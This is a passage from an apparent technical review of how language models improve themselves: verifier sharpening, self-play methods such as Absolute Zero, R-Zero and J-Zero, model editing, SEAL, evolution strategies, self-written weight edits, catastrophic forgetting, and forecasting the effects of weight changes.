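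Real verifiers are better on some questions than on others. Suppose the ratio is 4.5 on 60% of the questions and 2/3 on the other 40%.

| Round | Accuracy where the verifier favours right answers | Accuracy where it favours wrong answers | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 66% | 22% | 48% |
| 2 | 90% | 16% | 60% |
| 3 | 97.5% | 11% | 63% |
| 4 | 99% | 8% | 63% |
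| 10 | 100% | 1% | 60% |

The verifier favours right answers on 60% of questions. Accuracy rises in the first few rounds only because the gains on these questions outweigh the losses on the rest. It peaks at 63%, then falls to 60%, the long-run limit set by the verifier.

The model must also get some answers right to begin with, because multiplying odds of zero still gives zero. Assuming that the ratio stays at 4.5 is optimistic. The wrong answers that survive a round are disproportionately the kind the verifier tends to accept, so its ratio will usually be lower on the next batch.

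### Absolute Zero

People supplied the questions in all of these cases. In self-play, the model writes both the questions and the answers. The best-known precedent is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, without training on human games. The rules of Go determined the winner of each game, and a language model needs a substitute for them.

In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one model both proposes and solves tasks in the programming language Python. Each task consists of a program, an input and the resulting output. Suppose the program doubles a number and adds 3, so an input of 5 gives 13. The model can predict the output from the program and the input, find an input that gives 13, or write a program that fits examples such as 5 → 13 and 1 → 5.

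1. The model looks at a few of its past tasks and writes a new program and input that should differ from them.
2. Python runs the program. The system rejects it if it crashes, uses certain risky software packages or gives different outputs on two runs.
3. The system hides one part of the task, and the model tries several times to work it out.
4. Python checks each attempt. When the task is to find an input, any input that produces the right output counts.
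5. Reinforcement learning updates the model for both roles. As solver, it earns 1 for a right answer. As proposer, it earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, or nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails.

The proposer's reward favours tasks that are hard but possible. If the solver succeeds on two of eight attempts, the proposer's reward is 0.75, and if the solver succeeds on six, the reward is 0.25.

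The average scores of Qwen2.5-Coder models on standard coding and maths tests rose by 5.7 points at 3 billion weights, 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. The 7-billion model reached 50.4, 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on human-written problems. Most of its gain was in maths (from 23.9 to 39.1), although it had practised only on programs. A Llama model gained only 3.2 points, slightly less than the same model gained from human-written maths problems. On tests similar to the training tasks, the 3-billion model seemed to level off after about 200 updates, while the larger ones were still improving.

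The "zero" in the name refers to questions and answers. People still supplied the pretrained model, the Python interpreter, the three types of task, the rules for rejecting programs and the reward formulas. They also supplied one starting task, a program that returns its input unchanged, though the model could have started without it. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, training the solver but not the proposer reduced the total gain of about 7 points by 1.4, so most of the benefit came from practising on checked tasks rather than from learning to propose them.

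### R-Zero

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, removed the outside checker as well. They made two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes maths problems and a Solver that answers them. The Solver attempts each problem ten times, and its most common answer becomes the official one. If p is the share of attempts that agree with that answer, the Challenger earns

reward = 1 − 2 × |p − 1/2|

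less a penalty for writing near-duplicates. The reward is highest when exactly half of the attempts agree. The trained Challenger then writes 8,000 problems, and the system keeps those on which between three and seven of the ten attempts agree. The Solver trains on the majority answers, and the cycle repeats.

This is sharpening on questions the model wrote, with the majority vote as the self-reward. But the Challenger gets the most reward for problems on which the Solver is least consistent, and the most common answer to those problems is more likely to be wrong.

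Average maths scores rose quickly and then fell.

| Qwen3 base model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion weights | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion weights | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

The 4-billion-parameter model gained 6.5 points by the third round, 5.5 of them in the first. The larger models peaked later, but all three models declined after their peaks. Each round updated the Solver only 15 times, so the 4-billion-parameter model peaked after 45 updates.

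### J-Zero and other successors

J-Zero has the strongest evidence of continued improvement among the methods published in 2026. It adds a third model, a Judge, which scores the Solver's replies to both maths problems and open-ended tasks such as writing. A higher score raises the Solver's reward and lowers the Challenger's. The Judge then trains on pairs of replies labelled to show which is better.

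J-Zero bases the labels on two assumptions, not on the Judge's own scores. The first is that the Solver answers better than the Challenger, because only the Solver has trained to answer. The second is that a reply is better if the models split the task into parts, solved each part and combined the results than if the Solver wrote it in one go. Chu and colleagues checked both assumptions by having a separate model, Claude Opus 4.8, choose the better reply. It chose the Solver's reply 88% of the time at first and about 66% later, as the tasks became harder for both models. It chose the combined reply only 21% of the time in the first round and less than half the time until the fourth, so most labels on the combined replies were wrong by this measure in the first three rounds. In later rounds, it chose the combined reply 70% to 80% of the time.

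The system still improved on its starting model, Qwen3-4B-Base. Over ten rounds, its average rose from 44.9 to 54.4 on tasks with checkable answers and from 9.6 to 20.8 on open-ended ones, and both averages were still rising at the end. When Chu and colleagues reran R-Zero, it peaked in the second round, as did G-Zero, another 2026 method. With the Judge frozen, J-Zero improved about as much for three rounds, then levelled off and finished 1.7 points lower on checkable tasks and 4.4 lower on open-ended ones. Since only the Judge's training differed, this is good evidence that a fixed judge limits self-play, although a fixed judge was enough for most of the gain on checkable tasks.

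The Judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model that other developers had already trained on preference data curated by people and AI together. It has 8 billion weights, twice as many as the Solver. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* showed that even an outside grader doesn't guarantee steady progress, so ten rounds without a decline is an achievement. But Chu and colleagues stopped each method when its benchmark average began to fall and reported the checkpoint before the drop, so the benchmark results helped to select the model. The ten rounds also amounted to only 150 updates of the Solver.

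| | Absolute Zero | R-Zero | J-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Qwen2.5-Coder, 3, 7 and 14 billion weights | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base |
| What judges the answers | Python | Majority vote of the Solver | Reward model that keeps training |
| Gain in points | 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 | 6.5 | 9.5 on checkable tasks, 11.2 on open-ended ones |
| When gains stopped | Smallest model after about 200 updates | After three rounds | Still rising after ten rounds |
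| What people supplied besides the base model | Interpreter, task types, rules for valid programs | Choice of mathematics, voting and filtering rules | Trained reward model, rules for labelling pairs |

The gains in the table come from different sets of tests, so they don't rank the methods.

Other projects have extended self-play to new kinds of task. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains agents that search for information. In *MM-Zero* (2026), a Proposer generates a visual idea, a Coder writes a program that draws it, and a Solver answers questions about the picture. *LongZero* (2026) applies self-play to reasoning over long documents.

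### Why self-play levels off

Liu, Qi and colleagues blame plateaus on loops that produce more data without producing more that the model can learn. They define learnable information relative to a learner of limited size and computing time. Take the shortest description of the data that such a learner could use, and split it in two:

total description = length of the best model of the data + whatever that model can't predict

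Data can contain both structure that a learner can reuse and information that is noise to that learner. Training on a million alternating 0s and 1s would be a waste of time because they have almost no structure to learn, even though they have no noise. So would training on a million coin flips, which have a great deal of noise and no structure. Useful tasks have patterns that the model hasn't mastered but could, and such tasks become harder to find as the model improves.

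Self-play can miss this zone in several ways. The Absolute Zero proposer tended to write trivial programs that return their input. If the solver improves and the proposer doesn't, the tasks become too easy. A proposer rewarded only for difficulty may write confused or unsolvable questions, which add noise to the solver's training. Filters and penalties help with both the easy tasks and the confused or unsolvable ones. Without its repetition penalty, R-Zero's average maths score fell from 49.1 to 45.8.

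Liu, Qi and colleagues recommend passing the Solver's improvements back to the roles that write and judge tasks, giving the model more weights or thinking time as the loop continues, and bringing in outside information. R-Zero's results partly fit the second recommendation, since larger models peaked later, but each model's size stayed fixed during the loop. J-Zero's frozen-Judge test supports passing improvements back, at least to the Judge.

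*SCOPE* (2026), for example, brings in outside information. Its Challenger writes tasks from documents and can search for more. Given a text about the cargo ship El Faro, which sank in 2015, the first-round Challenger asked which hurricane was nearby and how many of the crew died. By the third round, it asked whether the loss was an unavoidable accident or a preventable failure. Answering that required facts from an investigation the Challenger had found. This gives the loop information that the model's weights may not contain, but in practice it also makes the loop rely on documents that people wrote.

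Chen and colleagues describe a study that reduces the problem to controlling what enters the training set and what ties the reward to reality. If either control fails, collapse usually follows. The odds calculation shows how a poor reward can go unnoticed for several rounds.

### Does reinforcement learning add new abilities?

If training on self-made answers only sharpens a model, then what the original model could already do, given enough attempts, limits what it can become. Researchers test this with pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt,

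pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems. Its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@128 is 99.9%. After training, it solves 60 of the problems 90% of the time and never solves the other 40. Its pass@1 rises to 54%, but its pass@128 falls to 60%. The trained model is far more useful, but it can solve fewer of the problems, even with 128 attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better on a single attempt in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On one maths benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead when each model had 128 attempts per problem. In another training run, the single-attempt score on the training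 problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts kept falling.

The base models seem able to reach correct answers through valid reasoning, not only through wrong arguments that happen to end in the right number. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 of the hardest problems it had solved in an easy maths set, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The pattern was the same in programming, where lucky guesses are very unlikely because a solution has to pass every test. The base model also gave fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions, so sharpening seems the right description of these runs.

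Their results also leave a lot of room for more sharpening. With each of six reinforcement learning methods, the trained model's single-attempt score stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, did raise scores at every k, but a model improving itself has no stronger teacher.

The theoretical argument for a limit is a proof by Davis and Recht, cited in the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), that a model which never produces a correct answer can't make progress with this kind of training. That is surely right if the model fails on every problem, but less decisive if it fails only on the hard ones. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so practice on problems it sometimes solves could raise its chances on others from practically zero. *Curriculum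 Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that standard training gets no signal from problems without a correct attempt, but argues that a curriculum, which controls the problems a model practises on, can extend what it can solve.

ProRL, a study whose title claims that prolonged reinforcement learning "expands reasoning boundaries", argues instead that the experiments were too short. Newer evidence only partly supports this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports that short training mostly taught a model to put its answers in the required format. When training continued for another 2,000 steps, accuracy with formatting ignored rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which is a gain in reasoning. But higher accuracy can also come from sharpening. The same study examined 29 easy maths problems that a model with 1.5 billion weights got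 wrong before training and right afterwards, and found that the untrained model could solve all 29 within 64 attempts.

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) takes a middle position, describing RL's contribution as "a few decisions the base model would not make". Something like this seems most likely for small open models, with RL mostly sharpening abilities the base model already has and longer or better-planned training making modest additions. The experiments are much weaker evidence about the largest models, whose developers can train for longer and on far more varied tasks.

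The two sides may also disagree less in practice than in theory. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the whole task about once in a thousand attempts. If training on the separate steps raises its success rate on each to 95%, it will complete the task about 60% of the time. This is only sharpening, because the model could already do every step some of the time, but it can now complete a task that it almost never completed before. In the next round, it can also learn from its successes on the full task, if there is a way to tell them from the failures.

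## Ways a model can change its own weights

Once a round has produced something worth learning, the usual way to turn it into new weights is gradient descent on selected answers. There are several other methods, and they differ mainly in whether a person, a second network, chance, or the model itself determines the change.

### Editing a single fact

The most direct method overwrites one fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used a method called ROME to do this in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. To find where the model stored the fact, they first ran it three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown".

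1. In a normal run, they recorded the signals inside the network as it answered "Seattle".
2. In a second run, they added noise to the signals for "Space Needle", which made the right answer less likely.
3. They repeated the noisy run with one internal signal restored to its normal value, and measured how much of the lost probability came back.

Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single signal in a middle layer, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately.

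ROME treats one matrix in such a layer, W, as a lookup table. Multiplying W by a key, a list of numbers that stands for the Space Needle, gives a value from which later layers work out its properties. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME reads the key k from the model's own signals, uses gradient descent to find a value v that leads to the answer "Paris", and changes the matrix:

new W = W + (v − Wk) × (C⁻¹k)ᵀ ÷ ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

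C records which keys are common in Wikipedia text and limits how much the edit changes their values. Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v. The values for other keys also change, depending on how much those keys overlap with k. If C has no effect, k is (1, 0) and another subject's key is (0.6, 0.8), that subject's value changes by 60% as much as the first subject's.

Meng and colleagues tested single edits on CounterFact, a set of false statements that the model initially rates as unlikely. After the edit, the model rated the new statement as more likely than the true one essentially every time, and 96.4% of the time when the prompt was rephrased. For similar subjects, it still rated the true answer as more likely 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit and 40.4% after ordinary fine-tuning. But the edits are narrow, so an edit that places the Space Needle in Paris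 doesn't change the model's answer when someone asks for Seattle's best-known landmark. The edited model also makes up related facts. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine, it credited him with the first vaccine.

A self-improving model would need to make many edits. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) made up to 1,000 ROME edits in a row. At first nearly every new edit worked, but earlier ones slowly faded and scores on ordinary language tasks slipped. Then, somewhere between the 100th and the 1,000th edit, a single edit stopped new edits from working, erased nearly all the earlier ones, and left the model unable to do the language tasks. Edits like this moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones. *Rebuilding ROME* (2024) revised the method so that it preserved performance on other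 tasks over long sequences of edits. But when *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) tested sequential edits under more realistic conditions, most editing methods averaged only 9.3% reliability, against 40.5% for a form of fine-tuning.

In model editing, people choose the fact to change, the new answer and the layers to edit. This works for updating who is president, but nobody has a list of facts whose correction would make a model better at mathematics.

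### SEAL

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) introduces SEAL, a method in which a model writes its own training material. The paper compares the model to a student who learns more from rewriting lecture notes than from rereading them.

1. The model reads a passage or a few examples of a task and writes a self-edit, which contains text to train on, settings for the training, or both.
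2. Fine-tuning on the self-edit produces a changed copy of the model.
3. The changed copy takes a test.
4. The model trains on the self-edits whose copies did well, so that it writes better ones next time.

The changed copies are temporary, but the model keeps the skill it gains at writing self-edits. SEAL therefore trains the skill of producing improvements, which most self-improvement methods leave unchanged.

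The copies take fairly little compute to make because SEAL uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes a large weight matrix, trains two thin matrices, and adds their product to it. For a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix and a rank of 32, this means training 256,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

In the first experiment, Qwen2.5-7B had to learn passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, and then answer questions about them without seeing the text. For each passage, its self-edit was a list of the passage's implications. Zweiger and colleagues tested the model on one passage at a time and then on 200 passages together, with 974 questions in all.

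| Training material | Accuracy, one passage at a time | Accuracy, 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| Passage only | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| Passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Passage and SEAL's implications | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone did almost nothing, so rewriting matters a great deal. SEAL's 0.7-point lead over the much larger GPT-4.1 in the first column is too small to mean much with 974 questions, but matching it is impressive for a model with 7 billion weights. *SPA* (2026), which proposes a simpler method, attributes SEAL's strength to a reward that favours text the particular model can easily learn from. SEAL overtook GPT-4.1's text after two rounds of training, and each further round helped less.

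The second experiment used visual puzzles from ARC, each of which shows a few examples of a rule and asks the model to apply it. In each self-edit, the model chose which of four ways to use to make extra examples, such as rotating or resizing the given ones. It also chose a learning rate, a number of training passes, and whether to learn from all tokens or only the answers. A Llama model with 1 billion weights solved none of the eight test puzzles without changing its weights. Its self-edits led to a correct answer 20% of the time before reinforcement learning and 72.5% afterwards. A self-edit designed by people scored 100%, because Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles that it could solve. Since that one self-edit worked for all eight, the model may have learned settings that work well in general, with little adjustment to each puzzle.

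Scoring a self-edit in SEAL takes 30 to 45 seconds because the system has to fine-tune and test a whole model. One round on SQuAD used 50 passages, with five self-edits per passage and three training runs per self-edit. These 750 small runs took about six hours on two H100 GPUs. As SEAL updated the model on one passage after another, the model's accuracy on earlier passages gradually declined, although it didn't collapse.

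Every passage came with questions and reference answers. A model reading new scientific papers would have neither, so Zweiger and colleagues suggest that it could write its own questions while the text is still in its context window. This would remove some human work, but the model would then have to select what is worth learning.

### Letting the model write the template

SEAL's developers wrote the template that told the model what kind of notes to make. In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), Cheong, Cong and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write this template itself and choose the main training settings. In one version, the model also saw an archive of the two best and two worst templates so far. The archive started with four templates from SEAL.

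The version without an archive rose only from 26.3% to 28.7% on the SQuAD questions. The version with an archive started at 4.4%, because the model had chosen a learning rate that ruined the edited copies. It climbed to 45.1% two rounds later, then fell to 36.5%. SEAL's best human-written template, which asks for several rewrites of the passage, scored 50.3% before training. Training the model on its own successful outputs then lowered the score to 40.7%.

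The search also narrowed quickly. By the last round, the five templates the archive version proposed had almost the same wording and exactly the same settings. They combined paraphrases with a list of implications, much like the two human templates at the top of the archive. No new template ever displaced those two. Cheong and colleagues suggest rewarding novelty, which seems sensible, but this experiment provides no evidence yet that a model of this size can find a better way to teach itself than people already have.

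### SIA

In *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026), one model decides how to change another. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the complete logs of an agent built on gpt-oss-120b, an open model. It then either rewrote the agent's harness or updated the agent's weights with reinforcement learning, and it also chose the reinforcement learning method. On all three tasks, Claude started with the harness and turned to the weights when progress stalled.

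| Task | Start | Harness only | Harness and weights | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the charge in Chinese criminal cases | 13.5% | 50.0% | 70.1% | 45.0% |
| Speed of a program for graphics processors (score) | 0.105 | 0.120 | 1.475 | 1.292 |
| Cleaning up gene-activity data (score) | 0.048 | 0.241 | 0.289 | 0.240 |

Hebbar and colleagues conclude that weight updates give a model knowledge that no harness can supply. The evidence for this is mixed. The speed result supports it best, since the program ran about 12 times faster after the weight updates than after the harness changes. On the gene data, the gain came from two lines of code that remove negative counts and round the rest to whole numbers. The harness search never proposed those lines, though it could have. On the legal task, the training reward came from running the agent's scripts on the test cases themselves,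 so the 70.1% score doesn't measure performance on unseen cases. The runs that combined harness changes with weight updates also continued after the harness-only runs had stalled, so some of the gain may come from the extra computing.

Hebbar and colleagues acknowledge that harness updates and weight updates are both optimized against the same fixed verifier. The harness and weights can settle into a combination that scores well but fails as soon as either one changes. Claude, the improver, kept the same weights throughout.

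### Networks that generate weight updates

A second network can also generate the weight change. Text-to-LoRA takes a plain-language description of a task and outputs a LoRA adapter for it, without a training run for that task. The network must first learn which adapters suit which tasks, and people choose the tasks it learns from.

Before Text-to-LoRA, two 2021 methods, KE and MEND, trained networks to turn a corrected fact into a weight change. In Meng and colleagues' tests, MEND inserted 99.1% of the new facts, but the model then preferred the true answer for similar subjects only 37.9% of the time. After an edit about Curie, the model also described the physicist Robert Millikan as a medical scientist. When Gupta and colleagues made MEND edits in sequence, the model forgot earlier ones almost at once. This is likely because MEND's network learned to edit the original model, which changes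 after the first edit. If so, a self-improving system would have to keep retraining its editing network, which would use up much of the time the network saved.

### Evolution strategies

In evolution strategies, nobody chooses the change at all. The method makes N copies of the model, adds different random noise to the weights of each, scores the copies on a task, and moves the original towards the noise that scored well:

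new weights = old weights + (step size ÷ (N × σ)) × Σ (score of copy i × noise of copy i)

Here σ sets the size of the noise, so copy i has the old weights plus σ times its noise. In the toy model, the single weight is currently 1 and its best value is 3, so the score can be −(weight − 3)². With σ = 0.1 and noise of +1 and −1, the two copies have weights of 1.1 and 0.9 and score −3.61 and −4.41. Multiplying each score by its noise and adding the results gives −3.61 + 4.41 = 0.8. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 1 + 0.1 ÷ 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.4, the same weight that gradient descent reached with that step size. Evolution strategies estimate the gradient by testing changed weights instead of using calculus, so they work with any score, and the computer only has to run the model.

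In 2025, Qiu and colleagues used evolution strategies to fine-tune all the weights of Qwen and Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters, with only 30 copies per step. A large model might be expected to need far more copies, because a random change to billions of weights gives very little information about any one of them. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, the models did better than with standard reinforcement learning. Sarkar and colleagues then gave the noise the same low-rank form as a LoRA adapter, which made training billion-parameter models with many copies about a hundred times faster than with ordinary noise. These results make evolution strategies a serious alternative to reinforcement learning. However, people still supply the task, the score and the size of the noise, so the model has no more control over how it is changed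 than in ordinary training.

### Models that write their own weight edits

Three papers from November 2026 come much closer to the original idea of seed AI, because the model writes the change itself. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Recursive Self-Editing*, gave Qwen3.8-27B tools for inspecting its own weights and internal signals, and blocked every form of training. In each round of their method, SELFWRITE, the model answers 500 maths problems and studies its right and wrong answers. It then writes a program that builds a weight edit. One kind of edit, which the prompt suggests, takes the average difference d between a layer's signals on wrong and right answers, scales it to length 1, and weakens it in the layer's output:

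new W = W − α × d × dᵀW

Setting α = 0.5 halves the layer's output in the direction associated with mistakes. Eight separate sessions each propose an edit, and the system tests each edit on 500 hidden problems. If the best edit beats the current model, the system merges it, and the edited model then proposes the next edits.

The five rounds added 1.20, 0.50, 0.10, 0.70 and 0 points on the hidden problems. On a separate test set, accuracy rose from 76.30% to 77.75%, equivalent to about seven more problems out of 500. That is a little over half the gain on the hidden problems, as expected when a system keeps the best of eight candidates, because the top score is partly luck. It is remarkable that a model can do this at all, but the gains give little reason to think that each edited model was better at editing than the one before.

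Fan, He and colleagues (2026) report a larger gain with Qwen3.5-27B in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. The model's best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The model often ran out of space before finishing an answer, and on one problem it repeated a single sentence 549 times. The instructions asked for an edit that reduced this failure, so at least part of the gain comes from finishing answers rather than from better reasoning. The model withdrew its edit in five of the eight sessions. Accuracy rose from one submitted edit to the next, but every session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't build on each other.

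Fan and colleagues argue that a model's ability to improve itself by editing its own weights emerges with scale. In the same family, the model with 2 billion weights made no edit, and those with 4 and 9 billion made edits that broke them, with the 9-billion model's score falling from 47.5% to zero. Yet *Self-WSP* (2026) reports that a model with only 0.8 billion weights improved by editing itself. The two results may be compatible, since in Self-WSP a fixed outer loop decides which edits to keep. Such selection can produce gains even from random edits, as it does in evolution strategies. Measuring how much of a gain comes from the model's understanding of itself would require comparing its edits with random edits of the same size that had passed the same selection.

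The methods differ considerably in how much freedom they give the model, but in all of them people provided the task and the score.

| Route | What chooses the change | Limits people set on the change | Task and score people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | A person | One matrix in one layer | The fact and its new answer |
| SEAL | The model's self-edit | Notes in a set format, or a menu of training settings | Passages with questions and answers; puzzles with solutions |
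| Template search by Cheong and colleagues | The model's template and self-edit | Training by next-token prediction | The same kind of passages and questions |
| SIA | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Harness code and LoRA adapters | Three tasks with fixed graders |
| Text-to-LoRA | A generator network | LoRA adapters | The tasks on which the generator trained |
| Evolution strategies | Noise, weighted by scores | Size of the noise and of each step | Any task with a score |
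| SELFWRITE | The model's program | Rank of at most 64 and at most 10% of a matrix's size | Maths problems with known answers |

### Catastrophic forgetting

All these methods risk catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new erases something learned earlier. Suppose the toy model's weight should be 3 for one skill and −1 for another. Training on the second skill alone moves the weight to −1, however well the model had mastered the first, because the loss no longer depends on the first skill. Training on both together moves the weight to 1, a compromise. A model with billions of weights can fit both skills far more easily, but only if some part of the training still represents the old one.

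The simplest remedy is replay, which mixes old material into the new training. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) applies it to fact editing and reports less damage over about 5,000 edits. Another remedy protects the parts of the weights that matter most. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that a model's general abilities depend heavily on a few dominant directions in each weight matrix, which repeated edits gradually disrupt. Their method preserves those directions, and they tested it on up to 20,000 edits. In *More Edits, More Stable* (2026), editors that kept adjusting the scale of their updates could even become more stable as edits accumulated.

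Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, showed that whether edits are made one at a time or all at once matters more than how many there are. On a Llama model with 8 billion weights, two leading editing methods failed after 2,000 edits made one at a time, but still worked when all 10,000 were made at once. Their method keeps a running summary of every earlier key, so that each new edit gives the same weights as if all the edits had been made together. They also proved upper limits on how large the weights can become. The limit grows in proportion to the number of edits for methods that ignore earlier edits and logarithmically for methods that protect them, but stays constant for theirs.

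After 10,000 CounterFact edits with this method, Qwen3-8B still recalled 91.3% of the new facts, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, was only 2 points lower than after the first 1,000. But it gave its original answer to unrelated prompts just 11.3% of the time after 1,000 edits and 8.8% after 10,000. A model can therefore keep its benchmark scores even when many of its answers to unrelated prompts have changed.

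A self-improving model must keep its skills as well as its facts when it changes its weights, but there is much less evidence about whether skills survive. SELFWRITE merges edits based only on results on maths problems, so it would merge an edit that improved the model's maths but damaged its French. Adding old tasks to the test would catch some of this damage, but it would require more testing in every round.

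Instead of changing its weights, a model can record what it learns in a collection of instructions, skills and memories, as in *Recursa*, a system by Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026). The share of unseen legal tasks completed in full rose from 30% to 55% with one model and from 35% to 46% with another. The model can correct or delete a bad entry without affecting the others. But an entry helps only when it is in the model's input, and the network itself is no more capable than before.

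## Predicting what a weight change will do

Most methods for changing a model's weights involve making a change and then testing whether it helped. If a model could predict the effects of a change beforehand, it would avoid much of that work. In 2023, people on LessWrong disagreed about whether this is possible. One thought AI could become very good at predicting the effects of weight edits, as it had with protein folding, and might then build new reasoning abilities directly into a network. Another replied that nobody can know which way to move the weights without running the gradient computation or something equivalent, which requires real feedback on particular inputs. A third accepted that prediction was possible but doubted that it would take less computation than training the model.

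The protein comparison also helps the sceptics. AlphaFold, which made protein structures predictable, learned from roughly 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over about fifty years. Its predictions take little effort because the laboratories had already done the experiments. The same physics also governs all proteins, whereas each round of self-improvement produces a different network, and measurements on one may not carry over to the next.

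### The effect of one small step

For a small enough change to the weights, calculus already gives a good prediction:

change in loss ≈ gradient · step + ½ × (step · H · step)

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results. H, the Hessian, describes how the gradient changes as the weights change, so the second term accounts for curvature. Gradient descent takes a step of −η times the gradient, where η is the step size. If the gradient has a squared length of 1 and the curvature along it is 20, the formula becomes −η + 10η².

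| Step size | Gradient term | Curvature term | Predicted change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.01 | +0.001 | −0.009 |
| 0.05 | −0.05 | +0.025 | −0.025 |
| 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | +0.4 | +0.2 |

The gradient alone predicts that the largest step is best. With curvature included, the best step size is 0.05, and anything above 0.1 makes the model worse.

It is possible to predict what a weight change will do, but, as the sceptic said, this requires running the model on real examples with a known loss to get the gradient. The formula also holds only near the current weights, and a training run takes thousands of steps, each of which changes the gradient and curvature for the next.

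The same calculation can predict side effects. If a gradient step of size η lowers the loss on skill A, the loss on skill B changes by about −η × (gradient of A · gradient of B). For example, if the gradients are (1, 0) for A and (−0.6, 0.8) for B, a step of size 0.01 lowers the loss on A by about 0.01 and raises the loss on B by about 0.006. This takes very little extra computing, but it only predicts effects on skills that someone has thought to measure and has examples of.

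### Why effects spread

Skills interfere because they share weights. One reason may be superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a direction across several neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three concepts with directions 120 degrees apart. A change that strengthens the response to one concept by 1 then weakens the response to each of the others by 0.5. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) found in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks pack concepts this way when the concepts rarely occur together.

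Researchers disagree about how much large models use superposition. Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, summarises an essay by Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who argues that networks mostly don't use it. He audited Qwen3-32B and judged that about 90% of neurons mainly did one job, while 2% to 4% appeared to mix unrelated jobs. Cammarata treats his claim as a working hypothesis. If he is right, people and models should find it much easier to work out what a neuron does, but changing that neuron could still have wide effects. For example, a neuron that only recognises dishonest speakers would matter in legal advice, fiction and computer security.

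### Forecasting a whole training run

Scaling laws are the most successful forecasts in the field, and they ignore individual weights altogether. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. For 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, this gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. Doubling the text would lower the loss by about 0.03. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described an accurate forecast of GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power.

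However, average loss is a poor measure of particular skills. If one token in 10,000 depends on a certain skill, and the loss on those tokens falls from 2 to 1, the average loss falls by only 0.0001. OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems, but reported that some abilities remained hard to predict. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published results and found that performance on specific tasks followed a predictable trend only 39% of the time. Seemingly minor changes to the experimental set-up could alter the trend completely.

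Reinforcement learning may be easier to forecast once it is under way. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2026) examined 13 models and 10 training methods, and found that nearly all of the gain in reasoning came from a rank-1 part of each weight update. A rank-1 matrix is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, as in the smallest possible LoRA adapter. This part also grew in a nearly straight line during training, so the AlphaRL method runs only the early part of training and extends the line to replace the rest. This sped up training by up to 2.5 times and kept more than 96% of the performance.

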